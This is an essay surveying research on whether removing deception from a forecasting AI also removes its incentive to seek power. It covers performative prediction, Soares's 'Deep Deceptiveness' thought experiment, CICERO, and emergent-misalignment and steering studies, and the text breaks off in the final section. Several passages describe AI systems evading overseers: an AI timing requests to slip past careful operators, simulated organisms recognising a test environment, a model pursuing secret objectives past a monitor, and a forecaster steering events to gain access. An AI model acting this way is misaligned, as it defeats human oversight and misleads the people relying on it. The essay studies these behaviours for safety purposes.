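# Whether deception can be separated from power-seeking in an AI optimised to forecast the future

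## Forecasting AI, honesty and power: what the question means

A forecasting AI, or forecaster, takes a question about the world and gives a probability for each possible answer. Developers train forecasters to be accurate, and people may act on the forecasts, which can help cause or prevent the events being predicted. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many depositors rush to withdraw their money. Readers consult the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw. A high probability leads some of them to withdraw, which makes a run more likely, while a low one leads them to keep their money in the bank.

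Suppose this forecaster never misstates a probability, so the newspaper always prints the chance of a run that the forecaster expects, given that depositors will read it. More than one number might pass that test, because the forecast itself can calm or alarm depositors. If training has pushed the forecaster towards good scores, it may benefit from whichever number makes the outcome more predictable, since predictable outcomes earn better scores. It may then also benefit from more influence, such as a wider readership or a say in how regulators treat the bank. The question is whether removing deception from such a system would also remove its reasons to gain power. Much of the answer depends on what "honest" means, and researchers use the word in two senses that are easy to confuse.

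### What a forecaster does and how people mark it

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes time series forecasting from judgmental forecasting, which deals with questions such as who will win the 2028 US presidential election. The newspaper's forecaster does judgmental forecasting. For a yes-or-no question, it needs to give only the probability of "yes".

A forecast can be scored only once it is known whether the event happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast of a bank run scores 0.01 if the run happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

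A forecaster can get a low score without knowing anything about the individual cases. If one bank in twenty suffers a run, a forecaster that answers 5% for every bank will average just under 0.05. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares language models with a reference forecast that ignores the content of each question and gives only the rate at which events in that group occur. A model that fails to beat this reference has added no information about the individual case.

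The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. This makes it attractive for training as well as for scoring forecasts, because a system rewarded for good scores seems to have every incentive to be honest. However, the guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, and this assumption fails in the bank example because depositors react to the forecast.

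### Why people proposed oracles

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and a forecaster is an oracle whose answers are probabilities. The hope that an oracle would be safer than an AI that acts is much older than today's language models. A superintelligent AI would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed, and by 2012 nobody had found a general way to make those goals safe. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers oracles as a way around this problem, since an oracle would affect the world only through its answers. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

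Bostrom had also made a more practical case in the mailing-list post *Re: Passive AI*. A wise user could ask an oracle questions whose answers would make later steps safer. An unwise user might ask dangerous questions, but would presumably have built an unsafe, world-changing AI otherwise. It also seemed easier to persuade people to ask a few good questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly world-changing AI straight away.

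Both arguments restrict what the machine can do but leave open what, if anything, it is trying to achieve. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter on oracles in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that an oracle could be a tool that isn't agent-like, or a rational agent that can act only by answering. The two might give the same answers to most questions, but only the agent has any use for the effects of its answers. Those effects can be large. The newspaper's forecaster, for example, can move a great deal of money without access to anybody's account.

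### Deception

To deceive someone is to cause them to hold a false belief in order to bring about a result. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) formalise a philosophical account of this kind in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*. On their definition, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the proposition although it is false, and the signaller does not believe it.

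Ward and colleagues define "believes" and "intends" by behaviour, which avoids a dispute about whether machines have minds. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. It intends an effect if that effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have chosen differently if the effect had already been in place.

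They test the definition on a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. Attacking benefits the target only if the signaller is weak. A weak signaller would rather retreat, but it cares more about avoiding attack, so it defends just as a strong one would, and the target doesn't attack. The weak signaller's defence meets every condition for deception. The target acts as though the signaller were strong, which is false. The signaller defends in order to produce that response, since a weak signaller could have retreated if the target were never going to attack. And because the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, its behaviour gives no sign that it believes itself strong.

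Honest error is not deception under this definition. If a submarine truthfully signals the position of a minefield and noise garbles the message, the receiver forms a false belief that the sender never meant to cause. Similarly, a tennis umpire who sees the ball with 99% accuracy and sincerely but wrongly calls it "in" has not deceived the player.

The same tests apply to the newspaper's forecasts. If a forecaster expects a 40% chance of a run even after publication but prints 5% so that depositors won't withdraw their money, it deceives them about the risk. If it prints 5% because its data were poor, it is in the same position as the umpire. If it prints an accurate 10% because that figure will calm depositors, it intends to affect their decisions, as the signaller in the war game does, but it doesn't deceive them about the risk because it gives them no false belief about it.

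Ward and colleagues concede that an agent's behaviour may not be enough to identify its beliefs and intentions, and that treating belief as all or nothing is cruder than using a continuous measure. The second limitation matters for forecasters because they report degrees of belief. A forecaster that believes an event is 60% likely and deliberately reports 55% has misreported its belief, but the definition offers no natural way to measure how deceptive the report is.

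### Power and instrumental goals

Power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, for example through resources, access or authority. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give this a mathematical form. Their model is an agent that moves between states of the world and collects rewards as it goes, with a different pattern of rewards standing for each possible goal. To measure the power of a state, one draws a goal at random, works out how well the best course of action from that state would serve it, and averages over many draws. In symbols, with s for the state, R for the reward function and γ for the weight on future rewards,

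POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V\* is the best total reward the agent can expect from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for merely starting there, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The extra option is worth having before anyone knows what the agent wants.

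Power tends to be useful as an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to share them. His leading example is staying in existence, since an agent that still exists later can usually do more for its goal. He also cautions against thinking of such goals as urges. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file tax returns, but filing them prevents trouble that would interfere with most other things people want.

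In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI with the goal of answering questions must form subgoals, such as choosing efficient ways to solve problems, improving its code and acquiring the information it needs. These subgoals are modest when the question is about arithmetic. But for a question about a bank, acquiring information could mean gaining access to the bank's books, which is a form of power.

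Power-seeking means choosing outputs or actions because they increase one's power. Turner and colleagues use the term more broadly. They count one action as seeking more power than another if it leads, on average, to states in which the agent has at least as much power, whatever the reason for the choice. By their definition, a forecaster whose accurate work impresses the editors and earns it a larger data budget has sought power, even if the budget did not influence its forecasts. Their definition suits theorems about which actions are optimal for most goals, but the worry about forecasters concerns how they choose their outputs, so the definition used here must include the reason for the choice.

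### Two senses of honesty

*Report honesty* means that the stated probability equals the probability the forecaster assigns to the event once people know the forecast. Suppose the forecaster expects that printing 30% will reassure readers and lower the chance of a run to 25%. Printing 30% would be dishonest in this sense, even if 30% was its sincere estimate before anyone read the paper. If it expects a 10% chance after readers have seen "10%", then 10% is an honest report. Oesterheld and colleagues use this standard because readers can draw no useful conclusion from the printed number if it can differ widely from the resulting probability. For this purpose, they assume that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the AI.

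In the bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. A forecaster can therefore satisfy report honesty with any of them and still have a reason to prefer one. The researchers acknowledge this, and write that ideally a superhuman oracle would not think about how to influence the world at all.

*Non-strategic honesty* requires that a forecaster not choose its forecasts for the effects they will have. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a forecaster honest when it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. An honest forecaster's outputs depend on its data, its starting assumptions and the kind of model it is, not on any preference about their effects. It can still be wrong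 if its data is thin or its starting assumptions are bad.

If the newspaper's editors asked the forecaster how likely a bank run would be if they printed 10%, and how likely if they printed 90%, it would answer 10% and 90%, based on what it knows about depositors. It would give the same answers if a run were going to bankrupt the newspaper or double the forecaster's own computing budget. The choice of which number to print lies outside the forecaster. In the design that Bengio and colleagues propose, separate code makes that choice, using explicit criteria that people can audit.

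A non-strategic forecaster can know the effects of its own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues distinguish predicting an answer's consequences from choosing the answer in order to cause them, and they freely allow the predicting. The forecaster will also have effects, since whatever the newspaper prints will influence what some depositors do. But it does not steer, meaning it does not choose a forecast because of what the forecast will make happen.

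The two senses differ most in a case like this one, where the forecaster keeps its report honesty while steering to gain power. It could accurately print either a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run, and it prints 90% because a banking panic would lead regulators to give it live access to every bank's accounts. Depositors who rely on that number hold no false belief about the risk. They may well be mistaken about why the forecaster chose 90%, but a standard for probabilities does not cover its reasons. An auditor who compared years of such forecasts with outcomes would find them calibrated, with runs following about nine in ten of the 90% forecasts.

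The case is invented and gives no reason to expect a real forecaster to behave this way, but it shows that report honesty cannot rule the behaviour out. Non-strategic honesty rules it out by definition, since a forecaster that picks 90% for the sake of the access is choosing its forecast for its effects. The definition does not guarantee that training will produce such honesty, and whether it can is an open question. Marking a forecast after the event checks the number against the outcome, but does not reveal how the forecaster arrived at the number, which is what non-strategic honesty concerns.

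## What removing deception takes away, and what it leaves

The forecaster that reports an accurate 90% risk in order to gain access to bank accounts seeks power without deceiving depositors about that risk. An AI system of any kind can have either trait without the other, so there are four possible combinations: deception alone, power-seeking alone, both, and neither.

An AI that both deceives and seeks power worries researchers most. Carlsmith (2024) uses "scheming" to describe an AI that fakes good behaviour during training to get power later. Such an AI deceives its developers about its goals because they would probably change those goals if they knew them.

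Flattery is deceptive but need not involve power-seeking. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes how chatbots tend to agree with users, whether or not the users are right. A chatbot that praises a weak business plan because users rate praise highly leaves its user with a false belief, but it may gain no money, access or authority.

An AI can also seek power openly. The newspaper's forecaster might tell the editors that live data from the banks would improve its scores, and ask them to buy it. If that is true and is its real reason for asking, the forecaster is seeking power without deceiving them. Finally, a program neither deceives nor seeks power if it just calculates the chance of rain from weather measurements and doesn't choose any output for its effects.

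Deception and power-seeking do not require each other, but a single goal could give an AI reasons for both. In that case, removing one might weaken the other.

### Deception as a means

Suppose the newspaper's forecaster has the goal of scoring well for many years, and access to the banks' records would help. It could falsely tell the banks that regulators require them to grant access, ask openly and risk a refusal, or do without the records. With no restrictions, it picks whichever option would serve its goal best on average. A rule against deception removes the first option, but the forecaster still asks for access whenever asking would serve its goal better on average than doing without. The rule doesn't change the goal, so access is as useful to the forecaster as before.

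The rule reduces what the forecaster can expect to get, because it removes every plan that works only while people are mistaken about it. This rules out scheming, since an AI that can't deceive its developers can't fake good behaviour. The forecaster also loses gains that depend on nobody objecting, at least where people would have objected if it hadn't misled them. If most of its opportunities depended on deception, O could fall below N, and the rule would stop it from seeking power without changing its goal.

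Removing deception protects people only to the extent that they can act on their objections. An AI strong enough to ignore objections would lose little by being honest, just as a construction company with bulldozers and a permit has no need to lie to the animals in a forest. But an AI would first have to pass through a period in which people could refuse it access or switch it off, and honesty would protect them most then.

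### Soares's "Deep Deceptiveness"

All this assumes that developers can remove deception from an AI and keep its other abilities. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that simply training against deception can achieve this. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), he explains why with a story about an AI designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. The AI sends instructions for experiments to people in a laboratory. Its training against deception has produced an internal mechanism that cuts off any line of thought leading towards deceiving them.

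While preparing its longest set of instructions yet, the AI checks its plan for flaws and finds that unusually long instructions have led to delays. This is because human operators stop to read long instructions and often discard them. The AI lacks this information because its developers kept the discarded cases out of its memory, so that it wouldn't learn to treat interruptions as failures. It extrapolates from the delays it does remember and estimates a more than 1% chance that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years.

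The AI therefore looks for the cause of the delays and finds that novel instructions cause longer delays, and that delays are linked to the kinds of questions operators ask that day. The obvious next step is to consider how the operators review instructions, but the internal mechanism blocks that thought. A part of the AI that deals with stalled work registers the interruption as a fault and tries a technique that has worked on other problems. It translates the situation into an abstract network of points and weighted links, then searches for a route to the goal. Some of the points stand for operators, and the weights record how carefully each one tends to check. The solution it finds is to send about a dozen small requests first, then the long one on a particular weekday.

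The mechanism doesn't react, because it has never had to detect deception in an abstract network. Developers could not easily extend it to such networks, since the AI uses the same format to play strategy games and solve routing problems. Every technique in the story is useful for ordinary work and none is deceptive in itself, but together they get the AI past its overseers. Later the AI translates its solution back into laboratory terms, finds that it makes perfect sense there, and starts investigating why it can't think about certain topics.

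Soares concludes that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts, because it is a fact about the world that deceiving the operators would serve the AI's aims, and a good general problem-solver is good at finding and using such facts. He sees two ways out. Developers could make it so that deception would not help the AI, or they could ensure that the AI never combines its techniques in a way that exploits the fact that it would. He thinks the second requires a far deeper understanding of the AI than people expect. He adds that success with a young AI would be weak evidence, because it may not yet have the abstract techniques that get around the training.

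Soares's story is a thought experiment, and he calls it fanciful himself. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center commented on a draft and asked why the AI would resort to an abstract network when something "far more mundane" might do. Soares agreed that the question was fair. Xu also thought that most people who want a non-deceptive AI hope to go beyond penalising deceptive behaviour and train it to report its own workings faithfully. Soares replied that this runs into a similar problem, because an AI can understand its own workings without caring about reporting them.

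A real case supports part of his argument. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying the evolution of simulated organisms around 2000, tried to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Eventually organisms evolved that recognised the test environment, stopped replicating there and resumed outside it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, organisms evolved that sped up their replication at random, so some passed the test.

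The organisms had no thoughts to monitor; selection alone had produced behaviour that misled the experimenter. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism in the main environment that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms no longer benefited from replicating fast in any environment, so they had nothing to gain by hiding it. This resembles the first of Soares's two ways out. The equivalent for a forecaster would be to remove whatever it gains from influencing events, instead of forbidding particular ways of getting influence.

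### Whether an AI could want to be honest

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the AI in Soares's example was bound to fail because it used all its intelligence to solve the bacterium problem and none to be honest. If it also strongly wanted to be honest, and endorsed that desire on reflection, it would use the same ingenuity to look for ways its plans might mislead the operators and avoid them.

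Byrnes does not claim to know how to produce such a desire. Rewarding helpfulness and punishing deception might or might not produce it. He compares this to ice cream: most people find eating it rewarding, but some embrace the desire for it while others see it as an urge to resist. Punishing deception also punishes getting caught, so an AI might learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid deceiving.

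Another commenter thought that training would favour the goal of inventing the bacterium over honesty. The invention is a concrete goal, while avoiding deception means staying out of a large and irregular category of behaviour. Training might therefore instil the invention as a goal and honesty as a set of reflexes, which the AI would later treat as obstacles. Byrnes saw no such built-in advantage. Each desire makes the other harder to satisfy, so the outcome could depend on which is stronger or came first. However, he found it plausible that rewards are more likely than punishments to produce desires that the AI endorses.

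To show that an agent can hold two competing desires without abandoning either, Byrnes offered the example of an agent that maximises

log(A) + log(B),

where A and B measure how far it achieves each of two aims. If A is progress on the bacterium and B is honesty, the agent divides its effort between them. But the formula also shows how much this kind of honesty leaves in place. Anything that increases A without reducing B raises the total, so the agent still has reason to acquire a larger laboratory or more computing power, provided it can do so openly. Its honesty also has a price, since it would accept half as much B in return for more than twice as much A. Byrnes was only showing that two desires can coexist, and he didn't propose the formula as a design.

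A strict rule against deception would not have this drawback. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of the safety we get from shaping an AI's motives will depend on something like rules or virtues that stop it from going rogue, and less on the AI wanting the long-term outcomes we want. The essay acknowledges the standard worry that an AI with long-term goals may look for the nearest strategy its rules don't block. The weekday request in Soares's story is one such strategy.

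One commenter answered this worry by imagining a company whose staff refuse to break certain rules. One employee proposes turning a problem into an abstract search and hiring contractors to carry out whatever the search finds. A colleague objects that this is a way around the rules, and wants to check the result before anyone acts on it. An AI committed to honesty might check its own plans in the same way. Others replied that such checks would have to keep up with all the AI's other abilities, and that building them would be as hard as reliably giving the AI any other goal.

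Even if the checks worked, they would catch only violations of the rule against deception. An AI that refuses to deceive anyone can still take power openly, and stopping that would require another rule or a change in the AI's goals.

### Honest plans that people approve

The post *How to solve deception and still fail* describes what could still go wrong if developers make an AI honest but also train it to produce plans that people approve. Such training selects for persuasive plans as well as good ones, and true statements in the right order can persuade people of a great deal. The AI need not have any manipulative thoughts for this to happen, because the training has already selected for whatever convinces people.

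The post compares approving such a plan to King Midas's wish to turn everything he touched into gold. Midas knew what he was asking for and wanted it, but he forgot that he would need to eat. People might also approve the first step of an indirect plan, in which the AI learns more about the world and then decides what to do next, but object to where the process leads.

The post admits that it attacks a strawman, because nobody in AI safety plans to solve deception and then simply maximise human approval. It also accepts that a sufficiently broad solution to deception might solve much of the wider problem. In a comment on *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, its author argued that supervising an AI's internal goals would not be enough either, because the AI would first need a good understanding of how people want it to interpret their feedback.

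A forecaster that developers score only against actual outcomes is under less of this pressure than a chatbot, because its score doesn't depend on anyone's approval. The pressure returns if editors choose between forecasters partly by how convincing they find the explanations.

### Asking the AI what it intends

People who put honesty first would respond to these concerns by asking a truthful AI whether it planned to take power, how it would do so and how they could stop it. They could also ask which questions they would regret asking, judged by their current values. An AI that answered truthfully would find it hard to take power from people who still had time to act, and it could also help them supervise other systems.

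This only works if somebody asks. A forecaster that chose to print 90% for the sake of the access would have to admit it when asked, but a newspaper that asks only about banks and receives only probabilities will never find out. Developers could require the AI to volunteer anything people would want to know, but that goes further than banning false statements and requires the AI to judge what people would want to know.

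People may also ask a question and not notice that it wasn't answered. *The Artful Dodger*, by Rogers and Norton, reports four studies which found that listeners can fail to notice when a speaker answers a similar question instead of the one asked. Rogers and Norton suggest that listeners are usually forming an opinion of the speaker rather than checking whether the answer fits the question. Auditors who know this should do better, since they can compare the answer with the question and ask again.

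True answers can mislead as well. If the banks asked the forecaster why they should give it their records, it could describe real benefits and leave out the risks. A ban on false statements would allow this, but the AI couldn't follow a ban on ever misleading anyone, because almost any statement makes some of a listener's beliefs more accurate and others less so. A workable rule would forbid misleading people in ways that matter to them. To follow it, the AI would need to understand what matters to people and be motivated to respect it, and developers who achieved that would have solved much more than deception.

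The asking strategy also assumes the AI knows what it will do. An AI could truthfully answer that it has no plan to take power, then form one a month later when an opportunity arises.

### CICERO

CICERO, a system Meta built to play Diplomacy, illustrates this last difficulty. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Each turn, they negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, so they can break any promise they have made. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that CICERO played 40 games in an online league in 2022 and scored more than twice the human average.

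One part of CICERO plans its moves, and a language model writes messages to fit them. Partly for the sake of honesty, Bakhtin and colleagues had CICERO base its messages on its latest planned moves for the current turn. But the planner recalculates every time CICERO sends or receives a message, and CICERO plays the last plan it computed. An offer of support can therefore be sincere when CICERO makes it and out of date a few minutes later.

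CICERO's promises about later turns have even less support, because the intended moves for those turns come from a model that imitates human players, not from the planner. CICERO also filters out strategically poor messages, so what it leaves unsaid depends partly on its interests. Even if every message it sent matched its plans, its honesty would still be strategic, because it chooses its messages partly for their effects.

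Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would help to defend the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that it was ready to attack. *AI Deception* argues that a change of mind can't explain this, since CICERO made its promise to England only after planning the attack. But CICERO's plan could in principle have switched after one message and switched back after another. The transcript doesn't show which moves the planner intended when CICERO wrote to England, so the planner's own records would be better evidence.

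The survey gives a clearer example of a false statement. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where CICERO had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Tying messages to planned moves could not have prevented this, because the message wasn't about moves. Whether it was deception depends on the definition. *AI Deception* defines deception as a regular pattern of behaviour that creates false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and does not require that an AI literally have beliefs or goals. Ward and colleagues' stricter definition would require evidence that CICERO sent the message to influence what the player did.

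Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often CICERO broke its promises. They ran 24 games with a total of 69 human players, who knew that they might be facing an AI, and used software to find messages that promised a move the sender then didn't make. CICERO broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to humans. Humans did so in 1.2% of their messages to CICERO and 1.5% of their messages to each other. Yet the players marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans.

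These rates are rough because only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and it missed betrayals of general promises such as an alliance. It also counted cases where a player changed plans without telling an ally, so a low rate does not measure how often anyone meant to deceive.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, and deception probably contributed little to that. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, in which some copies could send messages and others could not. Copies that sent meaningful messages ended with at most about 0.2 more supply centres, the territories that decide the game, than copies that sent random ones, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. These results suggest that CICERO took most of its territory through good moves. If so, it would have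 kept most of its ability to win even if it had been forced to keep every promise. However, games between copies can't show how a silent CICERO would do against people.

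## Experiments on honesty and power-seeking in language models

If deception and power-seeking have a common source in a model, changing one should also change the other. The most direct test would be to make a model more honest, change nothing else, and see whether it then seeks less money, access or authority. Researchers have run parts of this test, but they usually measure only one of the traits or change both at once.

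### Making a model more honest

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit its mistakes. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small set of examples) using 385 school-level questions, each answered once correctly and once incorrectly. After each answer, a user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

The model then did longer tasks, each with an objective it was instructed to keep secret. In one, it booked travel for conference visitors but had to use a single expensive airline. In another, it acted as a tutor and had to get the user's email address. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret objective, while the retrained model nearly always did. The retrained model also almost never confessed to an objective it hadn't been given. Questioning had an F1 score, which measures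 how well a test catches real cases while avoiding false alarms, of 0 with the original model and 0.98 with the retrained one.

However, the retrained model completed its secret objectives and got past an automated monitor about as often as before. It had become more honest about its aims without pursuing them less. Its honesty was also limited, since it still misled people during the task and confessed only when asked.

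The model's objectives came from its instructions rather than from anything it had learned, and none was mainly about power. The training also reduced how often the model followed its standing instructions when they conflicted with a user's request, from 72% to 61%. This may have made it more likely to ignore an order to keep a secret. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause.

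Other researchers check whether changing a model's honesty has side effects. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which adjusts honesty in small models, includes 40 control questions about topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, where the answers should stay the same. Similar questions about acquiring resources or resisting shutdown would test for a link with power-seeking.

### Deception and power in text-based games

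MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, can be used to study deception and power-seeking together. It consists of 134 text-based games in which labels mark choices that involve acts such as deception, killing and stealing. Its measure of power adds up physical energy, money, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained small agents to score points in ten of these games and then adjusted their choices without retraining them. A separate program estimated how likely each available action was to involve an unwanted trait, such as deception. They combined its preferences with the agent's own:

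π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_trait(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of taking action a, P_agent reflects the agent's training, and P_trait favours actions without the unwanted trait. The agent plays only for points when α is 0 and only avoids the trait when α is 1.

Before any adjustment, training the agents only to score points had made them deceive more and gain more power than a player choosing at random. With the random player's scores set at 100, the agents scored 142 for deception and 164 for power.

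Mujtaba and colleagues found, however, that power was negatively correlated with deception across the adjusted agents. They suggest that this is because the games often offer deception as a milder alternative to violence. An agent that refuses to bluff its way past a guard may fight the guard instead.

Agents that completely avoided a single trait had an average power score of 88. This average covers agents adjusted for different traits, so it doesn't isolate the effect of avoiding deception. These agents had also stopped playing for points, and earned about 12% of those available, down from 30% and the same as a random player. An agent that no longer pursues points has less use for power, whether or not it is honest.

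An earlier method penalised agents during training for immoral, harmful and power-seeking actions. Those agents scored 98 for deception and 106 for power while still earning 28% of the points. Deception and power-seeking both fell, but the method had targeted both. The result still shows that agents in these games could give up much of their extra power without lowering their scores much.

### Choices in written dilemmas

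In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has been faking its test results, but reporting this would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled every action with the values behind it and any risky behaviour it involved. The researchers compared how often each risky behaviour, including power-seeking, appeared in actions with and without a given value, such as truthfulness. They found that many of the values predicted risky behaviour.

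A comparison like this could show whether truthful choices tend to involve less power-seeking, but not how making a model more honest would affect its power-seeking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which uses the same dilemmas, explains that one action can be labelled as both deceptive and power-seeking. If the dishonest option often also gives the AI more control, a model that is only avoiding lies will seem to be avoiding power as well. A correlation between the two labels could therefore come from how the dilemmas were written.

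### Narrow training with broad effects

Another approach is to train a model to behave badly in one narrow way and see what else changes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. If such training always made a model both more deceptive and more power-seeking, the two traits would probably share a cause.

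Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. Their main test had 44 questions, five of them about power, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world.

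The main test counted answers that showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. It did not count answers that only expressed a wish for more power. A model trained to cheat on programming problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on this test. It is unclear whether deception increased without power-seeking, because the test could have missed milder forms of power-seeking, and sabotaging oversight can itself be a way to gain power.

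The mix of bad behaviour also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give incorrect answers. This suggests that a desire for control and a tendency to state falsehoods can vary separately. But incorrect answers include honest errors, so counting them doesn't measure deception.

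*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested honesty more directly, using MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to plain questions. Fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on insecure code lowered its honesty score on questions about disinformation from 71.2 to 36.8. Training on incorrect mathematics raised the score on those questions but lowered honesty on another part of the benchmark. In a smaller Qwen model, mixing 1% of bad medical examples into ordinary training data reduced honesty by 25%. These tests measured honesty and deception, so they don't show whether power-seeking changed too.

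### Harmful models that describe themselves accurately

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 incorrect answers to trivia questions. Harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from an average of 0.07 in the original models to 0.71. When asked open-ended questions about their goals, the same misaligned models gave answers that suggested both power-seeking and deception, but many answers were too ambiguous or random to classify, so there are no rates to compare.

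Across 15 models, including some trained on insecure code, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79 with their actual harmfulness. The more harmful models tended to rate themselves as more harmful, so becoming harmful had not stopped them from reporting it.

After Vaugrante and colleagues retrained the trivia models on correct answers, the models' self-reports matched their behaviour less closely. The harmfulness of their behaviour fell only to 0.43, while their stated preference for harmful options dropped from 0.92 to 0.09 and their self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also finds that self-descriptions vary, and distinguishes "coherent-persona" models, which tend to identify themselves as misaligned, from "inverted-persona" models, which don't.

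### Separate directions inside a model

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. In 2023, researchers working on representation engineering found a direction in these numbers that corresponds to honesty, and made models more or less honest by shifting their activations along it. If power-seeking had an independent direction, developers might be able to change either trait without changing the other.

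Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, created directions for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including deception and power-seeking. For each one, they recorded the model's activations on prompts that encourage the behaviour and on prompts that encourage neutral or opposite behaviour. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

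Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations on the two sets of prompts. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes an answer makes the behaviour stronger. Researchers call this activation steering, which is unrelated to a forecaster's steering of events.

Power-seeking was among the behaviours that this method increased most, compared with asking the model to adopt them. Bas and Novak built a separate direction for each behaviour, but they scored each direction only on the behaviour it was meant to produce, so their results don't show whether shifting a model towards honesty changes its power-seeking. Scoring the same answers for both honesty and power-seeking would help to test this.

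Such a test would need to account for damage to the model's general abilities. Across all 50 behaviours, the coherence of the answers fell from about 88 to 49 on a 100-point scale. A model may appear less power-seeking simply because its answers no longer make sense.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, to look for the causes of emergent misalignment. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, while weakening it made the badly trained models less malicious. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature linked to sarcasm did increase factual errors. Different kinds of misbehaviour can therefore have partly separate causes inside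 a model, although this experiment did not isolate deception from power-seeking.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text and that training on bad examples strengthens the unpleasant ones. This would explain why deception and power-seeking might appear together even if neither helps the other. Villains in fiction often lie and want control, so a model that starts to act like one may do both. Training the model to be honest could then reduce power-seeking by making it act like a better character. This explanation would not apply to a forecaster that lied only to get data.

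### Looking honest and being honest

In all of this research, a model that has learned to look honest can get the same test score as one that is honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training. These versions had been trained for capability but not for safety, so they differed from the o3 that OpenAI released.

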